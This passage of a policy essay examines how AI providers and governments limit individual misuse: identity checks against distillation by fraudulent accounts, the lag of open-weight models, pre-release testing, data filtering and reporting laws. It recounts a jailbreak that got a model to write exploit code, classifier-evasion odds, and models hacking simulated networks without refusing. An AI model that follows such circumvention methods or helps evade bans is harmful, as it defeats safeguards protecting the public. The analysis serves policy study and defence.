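Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) provides the best evidence of how determined customers get round a provider's restrictions. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but in February it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

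That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, or 11 a day if spread over two months, about as many as an ordinary enthusiastic customer might make. But the number varied widely between accounts. Moonshot collected 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic described as hundreds of accounts. If there were fewer than a thousand, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

The three companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. That reseller mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Even if the reseller had shown Anthropic a valid identity document for every account, Anthropic would not have known who was sending the requests.

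Anthropic worked out who was responsible without relying on identity documents. It compared internet addresses and the technical details attached to requests, found accounts that shared payment methods and timing, and sometimes got confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Monitoring can therefore identify people who never gave their real names, at least when they make millions of requests, but a lone attacker with a single account leaves far less evidence to compare.

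These companies had money and staff, and they wanted Claude's answers as training material. Their success doesn't establish that an individual planning a crime could do the same, but the individual would need only one account, or access bought from a reseller who has already dealt with the checks. A person could do a great deal of planning in 670 exchanges.

Document checks would hurt resellers much more than an individual attacker. If each usable false identity costs $50, a reseller with 20,000 accounts would have to spend $1 million, and spend it again whenever the provider closed them all. An attacker who needs one account would spend $50. The checks could still affect that attacker indirectly by making cheap anonymous resellers unprofitable. Anthropic responded to the campaigns partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the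 routes fraudsters used most.

### Stored documents attract thieves

A provider that collects images of users' passports and faces gives criminals a reason to steal them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users. Many had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age, and Anthropic's spokesman said his company asks for documents for a similar purpose. Victims can't change their faces as they would a stolen password, and criminals can use the stolen documents to open more false accounts.

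Newsletter writer Ben Geudens makes a broader version of this argument in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, blaming governments for forcing people to hand over data that security experts tell them to protect. The article's main example is the theft in November 2026 of data on about 1.2 million people in Flanders. The thief got in through a company that served municipal recycling centres, so the case illustrates the danger of large central databases but isn't evidence about KYC. The South Korean bank thefts are slightly more relevant because banks must identify their customers, but the data known to have been stolen are contact and financial details, not copies of documents.

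Companies can limit the harm from data breaches by keeping less identity data. Arlazarov (2026), in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, favours systems that limit how much sensitive data outside companies receive or store. OpenAI's age check does this if the provider learns only that the user is an adult. But the police can't use data that nobody kept to find an attacker a year later, which is why the Commerce Department's proposal required companies to keep records for two years.

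A compromise is possible because an AI company can enforce a lasting ban without knowing the user's name. A separate identity service could check each user's identity document and give the company a code that would be the same every time that person signed up. The company could refuse any code it had banned, and police with a court order could ask the identity service for the name. The identity service would still be a target for thieves, but there would be fewer copies of each passport.

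Some people would also lose access or stop asking for help. A woman hiding from a violent husband may not want her legal name attached to her questions, and many people in poor countries have no official document. According to Wallstreetcn, some users responded to the ChatGPT checks by suggesting a switch to models that run on their own computers and need no account. If many harmless users switched, demand for such models would grow, and providers would see less of how people use AI.

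### How much criminal money do banks' checks stop?

Banks have run know-your-customer checks for decades with poor results, which are a reasonable guide to what AI companies could expect. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. In 2020 the researcher Ronald Pol estimated that policies against money laundering affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover.

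Know-your-customer checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion complying with rules against financial crime in 2022. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, and it covers much more than checking documents.

But seizures understate what the checks achieve, because if a fraudster gives up when no bank will open an account, there is nothing to seize. The checks also make laundering slower and more expensive when criminals have to pay for front companies and for people who lend their names. Nobody knows how much crime these obstacles prevent, and the total amount of criminal money is a rough guess.

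The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Professional launderers move money repeatedly and can learn from their failures. Someone planning a single attack may never have used a false identity before, so a simple check might stop a larger share of such people than of launderers. But a country can tolerate a system that misses most dirty money, whereas a single missed attacker with a biological weapon could cause terrible harm.

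### Lasting bans, and fewer attempts

Identity checks are most useful for making bans last. After OpenAI banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025, she opened a second account. If OpenAI had required an identity document for each account, she would have needed someone else's, and a live selfie check would have made that document hard to use. Keeping her off ChatGPT might not have prevented the shooting, since she could have used another company's chatbot, but she wouldn't have got further help from OpenAI, which had already judged her dangerous enough to ban.

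Lasting bans also make the safeguards on the model more effective. Suppose again that each attempt to get round a classifier has an independent 4.4% chance of working, and that the provider bans an account after four failures. With one account, the attacker has about a 16% chance of getting an answer. With four accounts, the chance rises above 50%. If each new account requires a new identity, many people would give up before reaching four. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures, but limiting the number of attempts would still help.

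### Attribution and deterrence

A verified account can also restore part of deterrence by making attribution easier. A threat deters a person when the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost to them exceeds the gain. Suppose a fraudster expects to gain $100,000 and would pay $1 million to stay out of prison. If the police can identify one in ten such fraudsters and arrest half of those, the chance of punishment is 5% and the expected cost is $50,000, so the fraud is worth committing. If verified accounts let the police identify half the fraudsters, and they still arrest half of those, the chance of punishment rises to 25% and the expected cost to $250,000, so the fraudster does better to stay honest.

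Know-your-customer checks deter fraud only if the provider keeps a record that links the crime to the account, and the fraudster knows that the provider can identify them. A provider that wants to deter crime should therefore publicise its checks.

The improvement may be smaller than in the example, because many accounts can already be traced to a named person. A customer who pays by card has usually passed a bank's identity check, and the police can ask the bank for the customer's name. Document checks add most when an account is free, paid for with a stolen card, or paid for by a method that involves no bank identity check.

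Better attribution doesn't deter attackers whose own government won't arrest them or who expect to die in the attack. If a provider notices their plans in time, it can still ban and report them, and an accurate name and address would help the police reach them quickly.

The table applies to hosted models that require a verified account. The types overlap, since a skilled criminal may also live abroad.

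| Type of attacker | What KYC does | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Discourages casual attempts, makes bans last and gives the police a name | A first offender passes the check, and can go elsewhere after a ban |
| Skilled criminal | Adds cost and delay, especially for somebody who needs many accounts | They can obtain another identity or buy from a reseller |
| Insider at an approved organisation | Helps investigators if the employer ties each person's use to a separate verified login | The insider has a real name, a suitable job and permission to use the model |
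| Person abroad | Allows a ban, and an arrest if the local government cooperates | Their documents are harder to verify, and they may be out of reach even when the police know who they are |
| Person indifferent to capture | Helps the police find them quickly if the provider spots the plan | The threat of identification doesn't deter them |

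## What controls remain when a model can be downloaded?

Filters, vetting and identity checks depend on people using a provider's computers. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the provider has no account to ban and no log to check. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker had done this, no company would have had conversations to flag or had to decide whether to call the police.

The developer also can't recall a downloaded model, and anyone who has the weights can remove its safeguards. After researchers got past Fable 5's filters, Anthropic could add a classifier for every customer, but a fix to a downloaded model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

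Controls on a downloadable model therefore have to be applied before its release, or through the companies that distribute its weights or rent out the chips to run it.

### How many months behind are they?

Researchers usually measure the gap between the best hosted and the best downloadable models in time. They score an open-weight model on a set of tests, then find the first hosted model that did as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. The model was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

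The table compares that figure with estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute, including Barry's estimate for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It also includes estimates from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

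| Source | Date | Ability | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | Average since January | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

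Epoch AI finds a longer lag for hacking than overall, while CAISI finds a shorter one. They tested different models in different ways, so the table doesn't show which is right.

The true gap may be somewhat wider than these figures, because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on the questions in public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of tests and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself.

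None of these bodies gives a figure for the lag in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, but it didn't check whether the answers were right. The best comparison of ability is more than a year old. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and tested it on the practical knowledge that laboratory work requires. Zhang recounts that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model, which had come out about four months earlier. At that time, open models were evidently not much further behind in biology than in other subjects.

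### What would one person pay?

The cost of using a model depends mostly on how many tokens it reads and writes. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists Z.ai's price for hosted GLM-5.2 as $4.40 per million output tokens. A 1,500-word set of instructions is about 2,000 tokens, so generating it costs just under one cent.

An agent attacking a network uses far more tokens, because it has to read the result of each command, decide what to do next and often try again. AISI allowed its agents up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a simulated company network, or 50,000 times as many as the instructions. It estimated that an attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Much of what an agent reads is text it has read before, for which hosts charge much less. One attempt against each of 500 companies would cost about $23,000 with GLM-5.2.

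Harder tasks cost more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

Limiting access to computing power would therefore do almost nothing to stop someone who only wants advice, for example about a weapon. It could slow down someone who wants agents to work for weeks, but prices are low enough that a moderately successful thief could afford a long campaign.

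These prices also assume that a company hosts the model, and that company can log the requests. Keeping requests private costs much more. Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Buying them at Zhang's figure of $40,000 a chip would cost $720,000, and renting them at $3 an hour each would cost about $39,000 a month.

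A person of ordinary means can keep their requests private by running a smaller model on their own computer, if they accept one that is several months behind even the best open-weight models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

### From vetted access to free download in five months

In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to customers it had vetted. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two on three new simulated company networks and finds that they hack about equally well.

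Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the whole attack on a small network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, that is no real difference. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither could break into the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the results don't show that either model could get into a well-protected company.

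Vetting had delayed public access to this level of hacking ability by about five months. The delay was useful to the organisations that got early access, but Anthropic didn't open applications to ordinary security teams until October. A team that applied on the first day had at most five weeks before a criminal could download a model about as good as Mythos 5. In early June, Anthropic had predicted that other companies would need 6 to 12 months to match its Mythos models, so even its shortest estimate was slightly too long.

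The controls on hosted models remain useful after five months because the hosted models have improved by then too. At any given time, the controls cover roughly the most recent few months of progress. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's hosted frontier in 2027.

Filters on hosted models may also lengthen the lag, because some developers of open-weight models rely on distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. If a hosted model refuses to write attacks, a rival has less to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that reliance on distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than the best American models in July. But Kimi's developer, Moonshot, closed much of the gap within about three months, so any such effect was short-lived.

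### Testing before release

Testing a model before its weights are released is the last chance to find a danger while the developer can still keep them private. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. It reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

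This gave defenders four days' warning, but neither institute had the power to stop a Chinese company from releasing its model. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out three weeks after the weights.

Tests are also better at finding danger than at ruling it out. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted by Zhang, told a committee of Canada's parliament that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A model may do badly on a test of dangerous abilities because the testers didn't find the best way to use it.

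Other people can also improve a published model later. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more training, which raised the score on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws from 33.3% to 81%. A test of Kimi K3 in July couldn't have measured the abilities this training would add by October. An individual couldn't afford that much extra training, but a well-funded group could, and could then publish the result. A developer should therefore test what its model might become with further training, and leave a wide margin for error.

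### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this for biological weapons. It used automatic filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To simulate an attack, it then trained the models on the kind of text the filters had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

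Models trained on filtered data resisted learning the removed material. Safeguards that developers add after the main training, including methods designed to survive tampering, lasted less than a tenth as long. The filtering caused no measurable loss of other abilities.

This is the most promising result for open-weight models, because users can't restore missing knowledge by switching off a safeguard. But the models in the experiment were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The experiment also showed that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering would therefore hinder a novice more than a microbiology student who knows which papers to look for.

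Filtering seems to work less well for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The released version solved 81% of the tasks in the company's hacking test, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The extra training would have raised Kimi K3's score by 57 percentage points, and the cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points. The released version later matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests and didn't refuse any of the tasks.

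Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch and explains that the new model differs from Kimi K3 mainly in its later training. So Moonshot was removing material from the later training data of a model that had already learned a lot about software, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data from the beginning. The comparison suggests that developers should filter early, but it can't show how much this would reduce hacking ability, because *Deep Ignorance* tested only biology.

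### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Most people get open-weight models through companies that a government could regulate. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and ran it on rented cloud servers.

A law could require such a website to remove models that fail a safety test, or versions altered to remove the safeguards. This would make those models harder for casual users to find, but it wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded, and other websites could still offer the models.

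A duty on companies that run open-weight models for their customers would probably achieve more. These companies could add classifiers, keep logs and ban users, as the provider of a hosted model can. The duty would restore most of the lost controls for anyone who uses these companies, and most individuals will, because the largest models are expensive to run privately.

The duty would not cover people who rent only the chips and run the model themselves, or customers of hosts in countries without the rule. There is little evidence on how well either kind of duty would work.

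### Deciding not to release

The surest control is to keep the weights private. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

Some developers choose to delay releasing a model's weights. In August, Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company held back the weights to finish its safety work. By mid-October, Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking, so the delay lasted about two months at most.

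A company that keeps its model private achieves little while others keep publishing theirs. On Moonshot's hacking test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, higher than Moonshot's own K3.1 Pro, which did most of the work in the attacks on South Korean banks. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro private, a criminal could have downloaded DeepSeek's model instead.

A ban in one country has the same weakness. An American ban on open release would leave the best open-weight model 93 days behind the frontier, because that model is Chinese. A fully effective Chinese ban would increase the lag by less than three months, to 177 days. That is how far Raschka found the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, to be behind the frontier on 3 December. China has proposed export controls on some AI technology, but they would exempt whatever is already public. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the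 summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### The case for openness

Besides the difficulty of enforcing a ban, another argument for open release is that defenders need these models too. A hosted model's filters may block a security team's requests in the middle of an attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can then stop millions. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but that has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. Few of the world's hospitals and small banks are likely to get vetted access to a model like Mythos soon, but any of them can use an open-weight model today.

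Researchers also need the weights, because some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, is impossible without them. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model for hidden flaws without asking the company that made it, and can check the company's claims.

It is dangerous in itself for a few companies to own all the strong models, because they can read what their customers ask, change the models without warning and decide who may use them. A government can also pressure those companies, as the US government did when it forced Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. A state that misused this power could threaten far more people than a lone criminal can. Nobody can take a downloaded model away from its users, and a hospital can run one without sending its patients' records to another company. Rescorla argues that the public needs trustworthy developers of both hosted and open-weight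 models, because a model from an untrustworthy developer may contain malicious behaviour.

Open models also help people whom the large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla, a long-standing supporter of open software, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without an internet connection. Businesses also benefit from lower prices. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks from which Anthropic made its fortune.

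Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that Delangue's argument is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can replace its systems. Zhang adds that a defender has to guard every way in, because an attacker needs only one. These are good reasons to give defenders a head start, but weaker reasons never to release a model, because the hospital will eventually face attackers who have a comparable model and will need one itself.

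So for hacking, the best policy is probably to release models some months after defenders have had them. The present lag already does this by accident, but the defenders who most need the time often don't get access early enough to use it.

The argument about defenders is much weaker for biological weapons, because a hospital can fix its software but can't make its patients immune to a new virus. If releasing a model turned out to be a mistake, many people could die before anyone had a vaccine. But very few of the people who benefit from open models need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. The Māori broadcaster, the cassava farmers and the hospital's security team would lose nothing if the developer had filtered that knowledge out.

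## What can governments require, and does it reach individuals?

Every government can already prosecute a resident who hacks a bank or poisons a crowd, whatever tools they used. Newer AI rules apply mostly to companies, and affect an individual only if they change which models exist, what a model will answer, who can open an account, or who hears about a plan in time to act. The US government took a blunter measure in June 2026, when it made a company switch off its best model.

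### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, used the jailbreak described earlier to get Fable to identify software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon told Anthropic first, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the problem with US officials.

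At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

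The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique.

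Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, attackers could immediately get from other models whatever the suspension denied them. Anthropic ran those tests while trying to get its product back, but anyone with access to the other models and Amazon's report could repeat them.

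On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. The classifier also refuses harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging, and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained at launch that Fable was too restrictive.

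Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that in exchange for the lifting of controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The last promise is the only part of the episode that might lead an official to a particular person. But Anthropic's own wording is narrower. It promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, which might not include one user's alarming conversation.

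### Whom the suspension affected

The directive restricted access to Fable 5 by nationality, so as written it cut off a lawyer in Toronto but not a fraudster in Ohio. In practice, both lost access. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June over the damage to its business.

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. If there were 200 million, and a thousand of them intended serious harm, the suspension would have cut off about 200,000 harmless people for every dangerous one. The dangerous people could switch to another company's model.

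The episode shows that a state can withdraw a hosted model from the whole world within hours, without first going to court, as long as the company is within its reach. It also shows that the state can't use this power against particular individuals unless somebody knows who they are. During the suspension, according to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. That could let the company keep serving Americans during another suspension, but it wouldn't help anyone find the fraudster in Ohio. An order to close a named account would be far more precise, but the government would first need evidence about the account's owner.

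A broad shutdown might be justified in a worse case. If somebody found a jailbreak that reliably produced help with a biological weapon, every hour would matter and the inconvenience to millions of people would be a reasonable price. Governments therefore need a way to tell such a case from a minor one. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four points:

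- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point. The companies drafting the scale have an interest in low scores, so a public body should check how they apply it.

### Was the order lawful?

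The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, a website on national security law, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to limit semiconductor sales to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that using one to control who may use an AI model was new.

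It's unclear whether a model's answer to a foreigner counts as an export. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible, but thinks export law fits model weights best, and a Fable user never receives the weights. The government could argue that some answers are controlled technology, such as information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That argument would support banning those answers more easily than banning every conversation with a foreigner.

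Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The letter applied to foreigners from every country, but it cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries. In 2016 the department wrote that potential access to a technology doesn't amount to releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could reply that distillation lets a determined customer partly copy a model. The essay points out that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version a computer runs, but that the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

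In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. A court may never decide whether existing law does, because the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. The department's November rule on rented chips doesn't settle the question either, because it covers computing power and not conversations with a finished model.

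### Review before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that seemed to promise the opposite. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

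Such a review could affect an individual attacker if it exposed a weakness in the safeguards and the developer then fixed it. Otherwise the attacker gets the same model a few weeks later. The review also starts with a model's hacking capabilities, so the order gives no assurance about a model that is dangerous mainly because of the virology information it can provide.

The administration finished the framework's details in August but didn't publish them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with the latest capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the company is supposed to limit its employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who uses it. These precautions could hinder a thief or a malicious employee, but they last only a month.

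The voluntary scheme exempts open models, which a person can run without a provider watching. Officials told companies that they were considering extending it to these models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Even then, it would depend on Chinese companies' willingness to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

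American companies have more reason to cooperate because they saw what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The intelligence firm Stratfor reports that OpenAI objected at the time that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a company can't freely refuse a government request after watching the government pull a competitor's product. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, although its author is more favourable to the industry. The pressure is real, but a company that refused would not break any law.

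One short section of the June order concerns individuals. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. More prosecutions could deter some hackers within reach of American police, if investigators can find them.

### What the laws require of developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. The law does not cover a model that reaches the same ability with less computing.

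Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but few crimes by individuals would qualify. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also lists the kinds of event that count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

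The Tumbler Ridge attacker used guns, killing eight people and hurting 27 others. SB 53 would therefore not have required OpenAI to report her account in June 2025, even if it had been in force. The law probably would not have covered the hacker arrested in Seoul either, since he was directing his agents and seems to have caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act resembles the Californian law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Its main duties begin in January 2027.

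The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, meaning that it could do harm on a large scale. Its developer must assess and reduce such risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model and, if necessary, order the company to withdraw it. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the American order.

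Under the EU AI Act, an incident that leads to one death can be serious enough to report, but it isn't clear whether a user's crime counts as an incident involving the AI system. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. The code also mentions limiting access to vetted users as one safeguard a developer might choose.

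These reports mostly come after the harm. They can't stop a person who attacks once and expects to die, but they could help a company fix a safeguard before someone else exploits the same weakness. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants reporting to be mandatory in the United States, with a power to investigate, because voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". Arnold was discussing AI agents that escape their developers' control, but the argument also applies to misuse, which a company may prefer not to disclose.

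China goes furthest in making companies monitor their users. Rules in force since 2023 require services that generate text or images for the Chinese public to verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone number. A generative AI provider that finds a user breaking the law must keep records, report the matter to the authorities, and act against the user, for example by suspending their account.

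| Measure | Is it binding? | Does it require checks on users? | Does it require reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | No, but companies are under pressure to comply | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | Within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | Without undue delay |
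| EU code of practice | No, companies choose whether to sign | No, but it suggests them as an option | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| China's rules on AI services at home | Yes | Yes, of identity | Yes, of users' illegal activity |

The Chinese rules are the only ones in the table that would clearly have required a company to report a particular user to the authorities. They also show the danger of such duties, because Chinese law treats some political speech as illegal activity. A democracy could copy the duty but limit it to credible threats of violence, though this would again raise the problem of choosing a threshold.

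CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with foreign rules and finds that governments still disagree about definitions and scope. How a reporting rule defines an incident largely determines whether it helps against crimes by individuals. For example, a rule that requires a company to report only after 50 casualties does not help police prevent an attack that would cause eight.

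### Amodei's proposals for Congress

In June 2026, before the suspension, Anthropic had asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the law cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Developers would have to pay for independent evaluations and protect their models' weights. Fines would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation.

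Dario Amodei expanded on this at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also wants a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

None of these would make a provider check its users. They would affect individuals at an earlier stage, by keeping a model with weak safeguards off the market or by giving society longer to prepare for a stronger one. The effect could be large. If outside evaluators could delay a model until it reliably refused to help with biological weapons, every would-be attacker who relies on hosted models would face the same obstacle, including people nobody had suspected. The delay would not affect a comparable model that a foreign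 company had already published.

The proposals aren't law and may not become law soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes their reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the Democrats could push through a bill after they take both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist it.

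### China's draft export controls

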